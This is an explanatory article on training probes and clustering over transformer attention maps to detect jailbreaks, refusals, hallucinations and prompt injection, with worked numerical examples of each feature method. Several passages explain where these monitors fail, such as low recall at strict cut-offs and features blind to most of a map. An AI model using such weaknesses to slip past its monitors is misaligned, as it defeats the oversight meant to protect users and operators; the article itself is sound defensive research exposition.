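# Attention maps as interpretability signals: feature vectors, clustering and linear probes for safety outcomes

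## What is an attention map, and what does a probe trained on it measure?

An attention map is a table of numbers that a language model computes as it processes text. Each number is the weight the model gives to one piece of the text when it processes another. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current large language models, produces hundreds or thousands of these tables for every prompt, and anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware can save them. Since 2019, researchers have trained simple classifiers on the saved tables. The early classifiers identified grammatical structure. Many recent ones are built for safety and predict whether a prompt is a jailbreak (a prompt worded so that the model answers a harmful request it would otherwise refuse), whether the model will refuse, or whether its answer is made up.

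### How a transformer computes an attention map

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to every token's vector. A token's vector at a given layer is its hidden state, and the running sum across layers is the residual stream. Part of what a layer adds comes from a small network that processes each token separately. The rest comes from attention heads, parallel units that move information from one token to another. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer with eight heads per layer. Qwen3-14B, a more recent open model, has 40 layers of 40 heads, so it produces 1,600 attention maps in a single pass, one per head.

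Every head multiplies each token's hidden state by three learned matrices and gets three shorter vectors. The query stands for what would be relevant to this token, the key for what other tokens can match it on, and the value for the content that the head passes along. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of Q, K and V, the head computes

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

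The product $QK^{T}$ contains a score for every pair of tokens. The score is the dot product of token i's query with token j's key, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. Vaswani and colleagues divide each score by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key vector. Dot products of vectors with many entries tend to be large, and they suspected that large scores would push the softmax into a region where training almost stalls. In a model that generates text from left to right, the head also sets every score for a later token to minus infinity, so no token can attend to later ones.

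Softmax then turns each row of scores $s_{ij}$ into weights:

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{l}\exp(s_{il})}$$

The denominator is the sum of all the numerators in the row, so each row sums to 1. Suppose the third token of a prompt has scores of 2, 1 and 0 for the first, second and third tokens. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, their sum is 11.11, and the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head's output for the third token is the sum of the three tokens' value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. The layer joins the outputs of all its heads, multiplies the joined vector by one more matrix and adds the result to the residual stream.

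The attention map is the table of $\alpha$ values. The weights in each row sum to 1, so one token's weight can rise only if others fall, and the average weight falls as the prompt grows, from 0.1 in a row over ten tokens to 0.001 in a row over a thousand. The map doesn't include the value vectors, so two prompts can produce identical maps in some head and quite different outputs. Whether a large weight means that the model relies on the token is a separate, disputed question.

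A 500-token prompt fills 125,250 cells in each attention map. Across all of Qwen3-14B's maps, that makes about 200 million numbers, so researchers compress the maps before training anything on them.

### What a linear probe is

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on numbers recorded from inside a model, while the model itself stays fixed. The term goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who worked on image recognition networks and compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. For a yes-or-no label the usual probe is logistic regression:

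$$p=\sigma(w\cdot x+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here x is the list of recorded numbers, w holds one learned weight for each number, b is a learned offset, and p is the estimated probability that the answer is yes. To fit the probe, a researcher runs the model on labelled prompts, saves x for each, and adjusts w and b until the probe assigns high probability to the correct labels. Because a linear probe only adds up weighted inputs, if it succeeds, the information was present in x in a form that needed little further processing.

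A probe's input x can be any intermediate output of a model, not only a hidden state. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) defines the framework this way and explicitly includes attention weights. The main caveat, also from this review, is that a good score shows that x correlates with the label, but not whether the model uses that information.

A probe with many inputs and few examples can memorise its training data, so researchers score it on held-out examples. A common split is 80% for training and 20% for testing. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) studied harmful requests that each came in a prose and a verse version, and they kept both versions on the same side of every split. Otherwise a probe could have scored well in testing because its training data already contained the same request in other words.

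Accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, can mislead badly when one class is much more common than the other. In the study by Sorokoletova and colleagues, the model answered 1,072 of 1,197 prose requests safely, so a probe that ignored its input and always predicted a safe answer would be about 90% accurate. They dealt with this by repeatedly drawing smaller samples of the safe class. Many papers instead report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) defines it as the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. For example, if three refused prompts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two answered prompts score 0.5 and 0.2, the refused prompt scores higher in five of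 the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A probe that always predicts a safe answer gives every example the same score, so every pair ties and its AUROC is 0.5.

AUROC needs no cut-off between yes and no, which is why Bajwa and Poesio prefer it for comparing probes whose scores lie on different scales. A working monitor does need a cut-off, usually a strict one, and a probe with a respectable AUROC can then miss over half of the cases it should catch. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) tested probes for conversations with serious real-world consequences. Its best probe caught 43% of these conversations when false alarms were allowed on 1% of the others, and the best monitor built from a full language model caught 55%.

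### Labels for the prompt and labels for the outcome

A probe can learn to predict a label that describes either the prompt or what the model did with it. Prompt labels, such as "harmful", "poetic" and "contains an injected instruction" (an order hidden in text that the model was only meant to process, such as an email), stay the same whichever model receives the text. Outcome labels, such as "refused", "complied" and "followed the injected instruction", apply to one model in one set-up, so researchers have to run that model and judge its answers. Studies judge answers in widely different ways. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot", while Sorokoletova and colleagues used three other language models to judge safety and had humans validate the outputs.

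In an ordinary test set, the two kinds of label nearly coincide because a well-behaved model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones. A probe with a near-perfect score on such data could be detecting either whether the request is harmful or whether the model refuses it. Testing the probe on harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused can separate these two possibilities.

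Zhao and colleagues used hidden states from three open models to study prompts whose label and outcome disagreed, such as harmful requests that the model answered. They averaged the hidden states of refused harmful requests and, separately, of accepted harmless requests, then checked which average these prompts were closer to. At the last token of the user's instruction, the harmful requests that the model answered were mostly closer to the average for refused harmful requests. At the last token of the fixed template text that follows the instruction, they were closer to the average for accepted harmless requests. So for the same model and prompts, the hidden states grouped by prompt label at the first position and by outcome a few tokens later.

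Probes trained on attention maps can also predict a prompt label much better than an outcome label. Sorokoletova and colleagues summarised the attention of Qwen3-14B in 72 numbers per prompt and trained logistic regression on them. The AUROC was 0.997 for telling verse from prose, a prompt label. For telling safe answers from unsafe ones, an outcome label, it was 0.722 among the poems and 0.709 among the prose requests, where the standard deviation across test folds was 0.1. The AUROC for safety was this low even though the 72 numbers came from the first 50 tokens of the model's answer.

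They trained the safety probes on prose and verse separately. This was necessary because the model gave unsafe answers to 563 of the 1,200 poems but only 125 of the 1,197 prose requests. On the combined set, a classifier given only whether the prompt was a poem would reach an AUROC of about 0.72 for unsafe answers, as good as the real safety probes.

### Three kinds of probe with similar names

The word "attention" turns up in the names of several kinds of probe, only one of which reads attention maps.

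A probe on attention weights takes its inputs from the $\alpha$ values. In *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025) trained a logistic regression probe to predict whether a model had answered a factual question wrongly, using features computed only from attention maps.

A probe on an attention head's output takes the vector the head produces after mixing the values. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, fitted one such probe for every head in every layer of Meta's LLaMA-7B. They used the output vectors at the last token of 5,918 question-and-answer pairs, each labelled by whether the answer was true. Many heads did no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3% accuracy on held-out pairs. This result is evidence about the output vectors but little evidence about the attention weights,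 since a head could spread its attention in the same way over true and false answers and still pass on different content.

An "attention probe" does not use the model's attention maps at all. It is a way of pooling hidden states, and the name refers to the probe's own design. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, set it beside the ordinary linear probe. The ordinary version scores every token's hidden state $x_j$ and takes the plain average over the n tokens:

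$$f=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} w\cdot x_j$$

The attention probe, in its simplest form, replaces the plain average with a weighted one:

$$f=\sum_{j} a_j\,(v\cdot x_j),\qquad a_j=\frac{\exp(q\cdot x_j)}{\sum_{l}\exp(q\cdot x_l)}$$

The researcher trains the vectors q and v along with the rest of the probe. The probe has one weight per token, whereas a model's attention head has one for every pair of tokens, as EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, notes in its description of the method. Whether the learned weighting helps depends on the data. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* found it the most effective option overall. EleutherAI got mixed results with a single set of weights. With eight sets, its results were mostly better than with plain averaging, but on one family of datasets they were not clearly better than with the last token alone. None of these results is evidence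 on whether attention maps carry a safety signal.

### The first probes on attention maps

The practice of training a probe on attention maps goes back to *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019), a workshop paper about grammar. BERT, a language model from Google, had 12 layers of 12 heads, and therefore 144 maps, and its tokens could draw on text to either side. Clark and colleagues first tested each head without training a probe. For each word, they picked the other word that received the most attention from it (or, for some relations, gave it the most) and checked whether the two stood in a known grammatical relation. Some heads specialized in particular relations. One linked direct objects to their verbs correctly 86.8% of the time, compared with 40.0% for a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance. No single head did well on grammar as a whole. The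 best head found the word that a given word grammatically depends on in 34.5% of cases, compared with 26.3% for always choosing the next word.

They then combined the heads with a probe. For each pair of words, the probe took the 144 weights in one direction and the 144 in the other, multiplied each by a learned number, and turned the sum into a probability that one word governs the other. It found the right governing word 61% of the time. A small network given only word vectors and the distance between the words got 58%, so attention alone was barely better than a baseline that didn't use BERT. Attention and word vectors together reached 77%, but the same combination fell to 30% when the maps came from a BERT with mostly random weights, so the gain came from what BERT had learned in training. Clark and colleagues said they wanted to know what the model had learned, not to explain its predictions.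 Their probe's input was also easy to work with because every pair of words has exactly 288 weights, however long the sentence. But a safety label applies to a whole prompt or answer, and the number of attention weights grows with the square of its length.

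## How are thousands of attention maps reduced to one vector?

A linear probe needs the same number of inputs for every prompt, but the size of raw attention maps depends on the number of tokens. Suppose Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers of 40 heads, generates 50 tokens in reply to a 300-token prompt. The attention from those 50 tokens back to the prompt consists of 40 × 40 × 50 × 300 = 24 million weights. Ten more prompt tokens would add 800,000 weights, and if the weights were flattened into a list, most positions in it would then refer to a different pair of tokens.

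Researchers therefore compress the maps into an attention feature vector, a fixed-length list of numbers for each prompt or stretch of text. Every way of doing this discards most of the map, and the methods differ mainly in what they discard. They are easiest to compare on a map small enough to work by hand. This one comes from a single head and covers four tokens:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0.7&0.3&0&0\\0.6&0.1&0.3&0\\0.5&0.1&0.2&0.2\end{pmatrix}$$

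Row i holds the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ that token i gives to each token j, with zeros for later tokens. Token 1 gets the most attention in every row. This often happens in real models too, even when the first token only marks the start of the text. An attention sink is a token that receives a lot of attention but carries little meaning.

### Shares of attention by region

One approach is to divide the tokens into two regions and measure how attention splits between them. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, did this for answers that are supposed to rest on a supplied document. Their hypothesis was that invented details go with less attention to the document and more to the answer generated so far. For each head they take the row of the latest token and compute the lookback ratio. With N tokens of context (the document and question) and m tokens generated so far, it is

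$$\bar A_{\text{context}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\alpha_{j},\qquad \bar A_{\text{new}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=N+1}^{N+m}\alpha_{j},\qquad \text{LR}=\frac{\bar A_{\text{context}}}{\bar A_{\text{context}}+\bar A_{\text{new}}}$$

Let tokens 1 and 2 of the small map be the context and tokens 3 and 4 the answer. In row 4, the average weight is 0.30 on the context and 0.20 on the answer, so the ratio is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.20) = 0.60. In row 3, the averages are 0.35 and 0.30, so the ratio is 0.54. Chuang and colleagues average each head's ratios over a span of the answer, which is either a passage that an annotator has marked or a sliding window of eight tokens. Here the average is 0.57. They then combine the averages for all heads into one vector. Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, has 1,024 heads, so its vector has 1,024 entries.

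The formula uses the average weight per token, not the total. In row 3 the context receives 70% of the attention, but the ratio is only 0.54 because two tokens share that 70%. Averaging corrects for contexts being longer than answers, so a head that spreads its attention evenly scores exactly 0.5 at any length. Real heads are rarely so even, so the lookback ratio can still carry information about length. For example, if a head always gives 90% of its attention to the context and the model has generated ten tokens, the ratio is 0.47 with a 100-token context and 0.08 with a 1,000-token context.

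The numerator of the ratio also differs between papers, which matters when comparing them. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) restates the ratio with attention to the answer in the numerator, which turns 0.60 into 0.40. A logistic regression can fit either version, but every learned weight changes sign.

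The focus score applies the same idea to prompt injection. It comes from Attention Tracker, a detector that Hung and colleagues published in 2025. The formula in the detector's public code differs from the one in its paper, and Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, follow the code:

$$\text{FS}=\frac{A(I)}{A(I)+A(D)}$$

A(I) is the total weight that the last token of the prompt gives to the user's instruction, and A(D) is the total it gives to the data, such as an email. Suppose token 1 of the small map is the start marker, token 2 the instruction, token 3 the email and token 4 the end of the template. The focus score is then 0.1/(0.1 + 0.2) = 0.33. The formula leaves out the other 70% of the row, which falls on the marker and the last token itself. This keeps the attention sink out of the score, but the score can then depend on a small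 share of the attention. Because the formula uses totals, a long email can also lower the score even if it contains no injection.

Attention Tracker then averages the focus scores of a few selected heads, so the whole prompt ends up as one number. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, ran the selection on two newer models. They used 30 ordinary sentences and 30 that contained an order to ignore the previous instruction. A head qualified only if

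$$\mu_{\text{normal}}-\mu_{\text{attack}}>4\,(\sigma_{\text{normal}}+\sigma_{\text{attack}})$$

where μ is the head's mean focus score on each set and σ its standard deviation. This left 19 heads in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 12 in Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. The average treats all of these heads as equally informative, and the rule excludes any head whose attention moves towards the instruction during an attack. Kawasaki and Lee keep the scores of all heads as a vector instead. Their classifier weights each head by the gap between its two class means, divided by the sum of its two variances (plus a small correction for noisy estimates).

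Computing either ratio requires knowing exactly which tokens belong to which region. Kawasaki and Lee found a bug in Attention Tracker's code that misplaced the region boundaries for some models. Gupta and Tembey recorded the character positions of both regions when they built each prompt, then checked automatically that the corresponding tokens matched the intended text.

### Pooling by token role, layer group and phase

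Two regions can't show what kind of word draws the attention, or at what depth in the model. To try to keep this information, Sorokoletova and colleagues computed 72 numbers for each prompt. They started from a table like the one with 24 million weights. For each generated token, layer and prompt token, they kept only the largest of the 40 heads' weights, and then averaged over blocks of the table.

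The blocks come from dividing each remaining dimension into a few groups. The 50 generated tokens fall into three phases of 17, 17 and 16. The 40 layers, numbered from 0, fall into four groups: layer 0, layers 1–4, layers 5–6 and layers 7–39. The prompt tokens fall into six roles: figurative language, the harmful request itself, scene-setting, technical terms, function words such as "the" and "of", and punctuation. For phase p, layer group c and the set $P_g$ of prompt tokens with role g, the feature is

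$$f_{p,c,g}=\frac{1}{|p|\,|c|\,|P_g|}\sum_{t\in p}\;\sum_{l\in c}\;\sum_{i\in P_g}\;\max_{h}\,\alpha^{(l,h)}_{t,i}$$

and 3 × 4 × 6 combinations make 72 features. The small map has only one head and one layer. If token 1 is a function word, token 2 is figurative and the model generated tokens 3 and 4, the function-word feature is (0.6 + 0.5)/2 = 0.55 and the figurative one is 0.10.

Sorokoletova and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to group layers whose attention profiles correlated strongly on 20 pairs of poems and prose requests. To assign roles to tokens, they had three language models mark the figurative, harmful and technical passages and used fixed rules for the other roles. A token with several roles counts towards each.

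Unlike most attention features, these can be described in words, for example as attention to punctuation early in the answer in layers 5 and 6. But the vector depends on the annotation as well as on the model. If a prompt has no figurative words, 12 of the 72 features have nothing to average, and any value used in their place reflects a decision by the annotators.

The pooling also discards information. The maximum across 40 heads is 0.9 whether one head has that weight and the rest have zero, or all 40 have it. The last layer group averages 33 of the 40 layers into one number, and the pooling drops attention from one generated token to another. Sorokoletova and colleagues acknowledge that averaging smooths away local peaks and suggest studying heads individually.

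Prompt length also affects the features. The poems were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose requests. Averaging over the tokens in a role was meant to control for the number of tokens in that role, but the average weight in a row still falls as the prompt grows. Other things being equal, all 72 features are therefore lower for the poems.

### Sorted scores for each head

Some methods need no regions or roles. They look down the columns of the map, at how much attention each token receives, and keep only the most extreme values. The sink score of token i in a text of T tokens is the average weight in its column, counting only the rows that can see the token:

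$$s_i=\frac{1}{T-i+1}\sum_{u=i}^{T}\alpha_{ui}$$

Column 1 of the small map adds up to 2.8 over four rows, so token 1 scores 0.70. Token 2 receives 0.5 over three rows and scores 0.17, token 3 receives 0.5 over two rows and scores 0.25, and token 4 scores 0.20. (The 2026 paper on attention sinks prints the divisor as T − i, which would be zero for the last token. An earlier paper from the same group divides by the number of non-zero entries in the column, as here.)

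Binkowski and colleagues, in the 2026 paper, sort the scores within each head and keep the k largest. With k = 2, the small map becomes (0.70, 0.25), and a model with L layers of H heads gives a vector of L × H × k numbers. The vector has the same length however long the text is, provided the text has at least k tokens. But it doesn't record which tokens the scores belong to. In Llama-3.2-3B, the highest-scoring token was almost always in the prompt, and was typically the start marker. From the third place down, the tokens increasingly came from the answer, especially for maths problems. So the third entry for a head can refer to a token in the question for one prompt and to a token in the answer for another. Scores near the end of a text are also calculated from very few rows, and in the small map, token 4's score is just its attention to itself.

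In the earlier paper, from 2025, Binkowski and colleagues arrived at nearly the same numbers using graph theory. They treated each map as a graph, with tokens as points and attention weights as links between them, and computed its Laplacian, L = D − A. Here A is the matrix of attention weights, and D is a diagonal matrix that holds each token's degree, a measure of how strongly the token is connected. A number λ is an eigenvalue of a matrix if multiplying the matrix by some non-zero vector gives λ times that vector. For ordinary graphs, the Laplacian's eigenvalues help to show whether the graph has bottlenecks, and they hypothesized that invented answers go with a bottleneck in the flow of information between tokens.

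For the degree of a token, the 2025 paper uses the average attention that the token receives, which is its sink score. On the small map this gives

$$L=D-A=\begin{pmatrix}-0.30&0&0&0\\-0.7&-0.13&0&0\\-0.6&-0.1&-0.05&0\\-0.5&-0.1&-0.2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are the solutions of det(L − λI) = 0, where I is the identity matrix. Every entry above the diagonal is zero, and the determinant of such a matrix is the product of its diagonal entries. The equation is therefore

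$$(-0.30-\lambda)(-0.13-\lambda)(-0.05-\lambda)(0-\lambda)=0$$

and the eigenvalues are the diagonal entries themselves: −0.30, −0.13, −0.05 and 0. For any attention map of this kind,

$$\lambda_i=s_i-\alpha_{ii}$$

so each eigenvalue is a token's sink score minus its attention to itself. The 2025 paper used the triangular shape as a shortcut, because it makes an expensive computation unnecessary. The 2026 paper spelled out the link to attention sinks.

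This identity weakens the original motivation. Weights off the diagonal affect the eigenvalues only through the column averages, so the eigenvalues are a poor measure of the routes information takes through the graph, and bottlenecks depend on those routes. The features may still predict well, but probably not because they detect bottlenecks.

Sorting also makes the two vectors less alike than the identity suggests. The first token's attention to itself is always 1, so its eigenvalue is never above zero, and the last token's eigenvalue is always exactly zero. In the small map, token 1 has the highest sink score but the lowest eigenvalue. Its score is therefore among the two largest sink scores, but the two largest eigenvalues, 0 and −0.05, belong to other tokens.

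Keeping k values for every head produces long vectors. Binkowski and colleagues (2025) tried values of k up to 100, which gives 102,400 numbers for a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, on datasets of 817 to 10,000 questions. They reduced these to 512 with principal component analysis, which replaces the numbers with a smaller set of weighted sums that retain as much of the variation as possible. After this step, no input to the probe corresponds to a single head. *MMD-Flagger* (Mitsuzawa and Garreau, 2025) reuses the sorted eigenvalues to represent an answer. It needs no labels, but it compares the answer with 50 others that the model samples for the same prompt.

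A third feature of this type uses only the diagonal. It comes from LLM-Check, a 2024 detector by Sriramanan and colleagues, and is the logarithm of the map's determinant, divided by the number of tokens:

$$\frac{1}{T}\log\det A=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log\alpha_{ii}$$

The determinant of the small map is 1 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.018. Its natural logarithm is −4.02, and dividing by four gives −1.00. LLM-Check averages this value over the heads of a layer, while the version in the 2025 paper keeps one number per head so that a probe can weight them. The value falls when tokens attend to a sink instead of to themselves. It is also sensitive to single tokens, because the logarithm of a very small weight is a large negative number. A token whose attention weight on itself is 0.001 adds −6.9 to the sum, compared with −4.02 for all four tokens in the small map.

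### Spanning trees between prompt and answer

Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, combined the graph with the division into prompt and answer. They define the distance between two tokens as 1 minus the attention weight between them, so that strong attention means a short distance. They set all distances within the prompt to zero, because they suspected that links between prompt tokens would mostly add noise. Then they look for the cheapest set of links that connects every answer token to the prompt, either directly or through other answer tokens. If the prompt counts as a single point, this set is a minimum spanning tree. With R as the set of answer tokens, a head's score is

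$$d=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\text{tree}}(1-\alpha_{ij})$$

In the small map, tokens 1 and 2 are again the prompt, and tokens 3 and 4 are the answer. The shortest link for token 3 goes to token 1 and has length 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The shortest link for token 4 also goes to token 1 and has length 0.5, compared with 0.8 for its link to token 3. The total is 0.9, and dividing by the two answer tokens gives a score of 0.45. An answer whose tokens have only weak links to the prompt and to each other would score close to 1.

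The final score is an average over at most ten heads. Bazarova and colleagues select these using a small set of labelled answers, ranking heads by how much higher their scores are on invented answers than on grounded ones. The method therefore needs labels, although they call it training-free.

The tree keeps one link per answer token and drops all other weights. In the example, both links go to token 1. If token 1 is the start marker, the low score shows strong attention to the marker but doesn't show whether the answer draws on the document. The 2026 paper on attention sinks similarly notes that sinks are likely to end up in the tree because they are a short distance from many tokens.

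How much all these summaries leave out is easy to see from a second map. Change row 3 to (0.55, 0.15, 0.3) and row 4 to (0.55, 0.05, 0.2, 0.2), and leave the first two rows alone. Token 4 now gives token 2 half as much attention as before, and token 3 gives it half as much again. With the same assumptions about which token is which, only the focus score changes:

| Feature | Numbers for 40 layers of 40 heads | First map | Second map |
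|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratio, averaged over the answer | 1,600 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Focus score | 1 (average of selected heads) or 1,600 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Pooling by role, layer group and phase | 72 | 0.55, 0.10 | 0.55, 0.10 |
| Two largest sink scores | 1,600 × k | 0.70, 0.25 | 0.70, 0.25 |
| Two largest Laplacian eigenvalues | 1,600 × k | 0, −0.05 | 0, −0.05 |
| Log-determinant per token | 1,600 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
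| Spanning tree | 1 (average of selected heads) | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The focus score detects the change because it uses only one row, which also means it would miss any change in the other three rows.

### Networks trained on whole maps

Instead of choosing a formula, researchers can give a neural network the whole map and let training find the features. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) did this in *Guess or Recall?* for text that a model reproduces word for word from its training data. They used Pythia, a family of open models whose training data is public. Every sample had a 32-token prompt and the 32 tokens that followed, so all the maps were the same size. They pooled the heads within each layer, using the maximum and the average, and stacked the resulting 64 × 64 maps like the colour channels of a photograph, with one channel per layer.

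A convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, slides small grids of learned weights across this stack. Each grid responds to a pattern the same way wherever it occurs. Dentan and colleagues argue that this suits attention maps, since moving a phrase within a text mostly just moves its attention pattern. Some patterns are visible in the maps. A line break appears as a vertical bar because many later tokens attend to it, and a repeated passage appears as a diagonal line.

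The networks sorted samples into three categories: text the model had not memorised, text it could largely guess from the prompt, and text it recalled. The lowest F1 score for any category was 89.0%. F1 combines the share of a category's samples that a classifier finds with the share of its assignments to that category that are correct. The categories partly reflect the method, because Dentan and colleagues tried 54 ways of sorting the samples and adopted the one the networks learned best. The learned features are also hard to interpret. Standard tools for explaining image networks did not work well with up to 36 such varied channels, so Dentan and colleagues developed their own to find which regions of the maps mattered.

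Pooling the heads, as Dentan and colleagues did, loses the differences between them, but keeping every head separate ties the vector to one model. In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) compared lookback ratios in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. For the same invented token, they paired each head with the head in the same position in the other model. The correlation across the 1,024 pairs was 0.04, so the weight a probe learns for head 13 of layer 30 in one model doesn't apply to head 13 of layer 30 in the other.

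The heads in a transformer layer have no natural order, because swapping two of them, along with their blocks of the matrix that mixes the heads' outputs, doesn't change the function the layer computes. Chuang and colleagues faced a version of this problem when they wanted to use a probe trained on Llama-2-7B with the 13B model. They fitted a linear regression to estimate the smaller model's 1,024 ratios, one per head, from the larger model's 1,600.

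Bar-Shalom and colleagues instead built a network whose output doesn't depend on the order of heads within a layer. It treats the text as a graph of tokens in which each link carries the attention weights from all layers and heads, and passes information along the links from earlier tokens to later ones. Its design lets it accept maps from a model it wasn't trained on. It also uses the probabilities the language model assigned to the tokens, so its results are not evidence about attention maps alone.

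### Getting the maps out of a model

All of these methods need access to the model's attention weights while it runs. A monitor limited to a company's API doesn't have this access, so the methods are mainly for operators who run an open-weight model themselves. These operators usually use fast attention kernels, optimised GPU routines that make long prompts practical. The kernels compute a head's output block by block without writing out the full map. Gupta and Tembey found that they do not return the weights, so Attention Tracker had to be run with "eager" attention, the slower standard implementation that builds the full map. The four other detectors in their comparison use hidden states and could run with optimised attention.

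Eager attention needs a lot of memory for long texts. At 10,000 tokens, the maps of a single layer with 40 heads take 8 GB at 16-bit precision. Sorokoletova and colleagues worked with much shorter texts on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory, and they stopped generation after 50 tokens to avoid running out. Their 2,397 prompts still produced about 600 GB of attention data, or about 250 MB per prompt.

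Saving features instead of maps avoids most of the storage. The lookback ratio, for example, needs only two sums per head for each generated token. But trying a different feature later means running the model again on every prompt.

Newer architectures can also limit which layers have full attention maps, and software can't remove that limit. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a hybrid model that uses full attention only in every fourth layer, so Gupta and Tembey could get full maps from only ten of its 40 layers (3, 7, 11 and so on up to 39). Features designed for an older model may therefore not work on a newer one. With the four layer groups used for Qwen3-14B, the groups for layer 0 and layers 5–6 would have no full maps, the group for layers 1–4 would have maps from one layer, and the last group would have maps from the other nine.

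## What can clustering attention vectors show?

Clustering sorts feature vectors into groups of similar vectors and, unlike a linear probe, needs no labelled examples. Researchers use it to explore attention data, and sometimes as evidence that a model processes two kinds of prompt differently.

Clustering can group heads, layers or prompts. To cluster heads or layers, a researcher describes each one by its average behaviour over many texts. To cluster prompts, the researcher needs one vector per prompt, such as the 72 pooled numbers from Qwen3-14B. Clusters of heads or layers show how the model is organised, but they don't directly show why it refuses one prompt and answers another, so only clusters of prompts can be compared with safety outcomes.

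### Ward's method

Ward's method, which Sorokoletova and colleagues used to group the layers of Qwen3-14B, starts with every item in a cluster of its own and merges two clusters at a time until one is left. It tries to keep the clusters tight. The measure of tightness is the within-cluster sum of squares, which adds up every item's squared distance from the mean of its cluster. At each step the algorithm picks the merge that increases this sum least. For clusters a and b with $n_a$ and $n_b$ items and means $m_a$ and $m_b$, the increase is

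$$\Delta(a,b)=\frac{n_a n_b}{n_a+n_b}\,\lVert m_a-m_b\rVert^2$$

Suppose five heads give 10, 14, 30, 70 and 80% of their attention to the start marker. The algorithm computes the distances between all pairs and first merges 10 and 14, which increases the within-cluster sum of squares the least, by ½ × 4² = 8. It then merges 70 and 80, which increases the sum by 50. The cluster {10, 14} has a mean of 12, so adding 30 to it increases the sum by ⅔ × 18² = 216. The last merge joins {10, 14, 30} and {70, 80}, whose means are 18 and 75, and increases the sum by 6/5 × 57² ≈ 3,899.

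These merges form a tree, and the researcher decides where to cut it. Undoing the last merge leaves two clusters, and undoing the last two leaves three. The jump in cost from 216 to 3,899 is a good reason to stop at two clusters. Trees built from real data often have no such jump, and the algorithm produces a tree from any data, including random noise.

Ward's formula assumes straight-line distance, but researchers often compare attention profiles by their correlation r. The two are compatible if every profile has n entries and has been rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, because the squared distance between two profiles is then 2n(1 − r). Another option is average linkage, which merges the two clusters with the smallest mean distance between their members. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) clusters attention profiles this way, with 1 − r as the distance, and cuts the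 tree at 0.50. It points out that two heads in the same cluster can still correlate below 0.50, because the cut applies to an average.

Clustering can reveal groups that nobody was looking for. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), which did not use attention maps, applied Ward's method to similarities between training examples and changes in a model's behaviour. One group contained harmful prompts that the model refused before a round of training and answered afterwards. In the training examples linked to these prompts, the labels wrongly ranked the harmful answer above the refusal.

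### Principal component analysis

Many plots that seem to show clusters come from principal component analysis, which doesn't cluster anything. It looks for the direction along which the data vary most:

$$w_1=\arg\max_{\lVert w\rVert=1}\text{Var}(w\cdot x)$$

After $w_1$, each axis is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all earlier axes. A prompt's position on each axis is a weighted sum of its features. The variance along axis $i$ is an eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ of the features' covariance matrix (the table of their variances and covariances), so the first axis accounts for a share $\lambda_1/\sum_i\lambda_i$ of the total variance.

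The method does not assign prompts to groups, and it computes the axes without using labels. A plot of the first two or three axes can therefore leave out the direction that separates refusals from answers.

Researchers also use t-SNE, a plotting method designed to keep near neighbours together, though it doesn't preserve larger distances reliably. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) show a t-SNE plot in which jailbreaks and harmless prompts are clearly separated. Their features came from attention-layer outputs and hidden states, so the plot isn't evidence about attention maps. They also caution that a layer where the two kinds of prompt separate well isn't necessarily a cause of the jailbreak.

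### Groups of heads, from BERT onwards

Researchers first grouped attention heads in 2019. Clark and colleagues compared every pair of BERT's 144 heads using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two heads distribute a token's attention identically and grows as they differ. They summed the divergences over many tokens and plotted the heads in two dimensions, with distances that matched these sums as closely as possible. Heads with similar behaviour formed visible clumps, and heads from the same layer were often close together.

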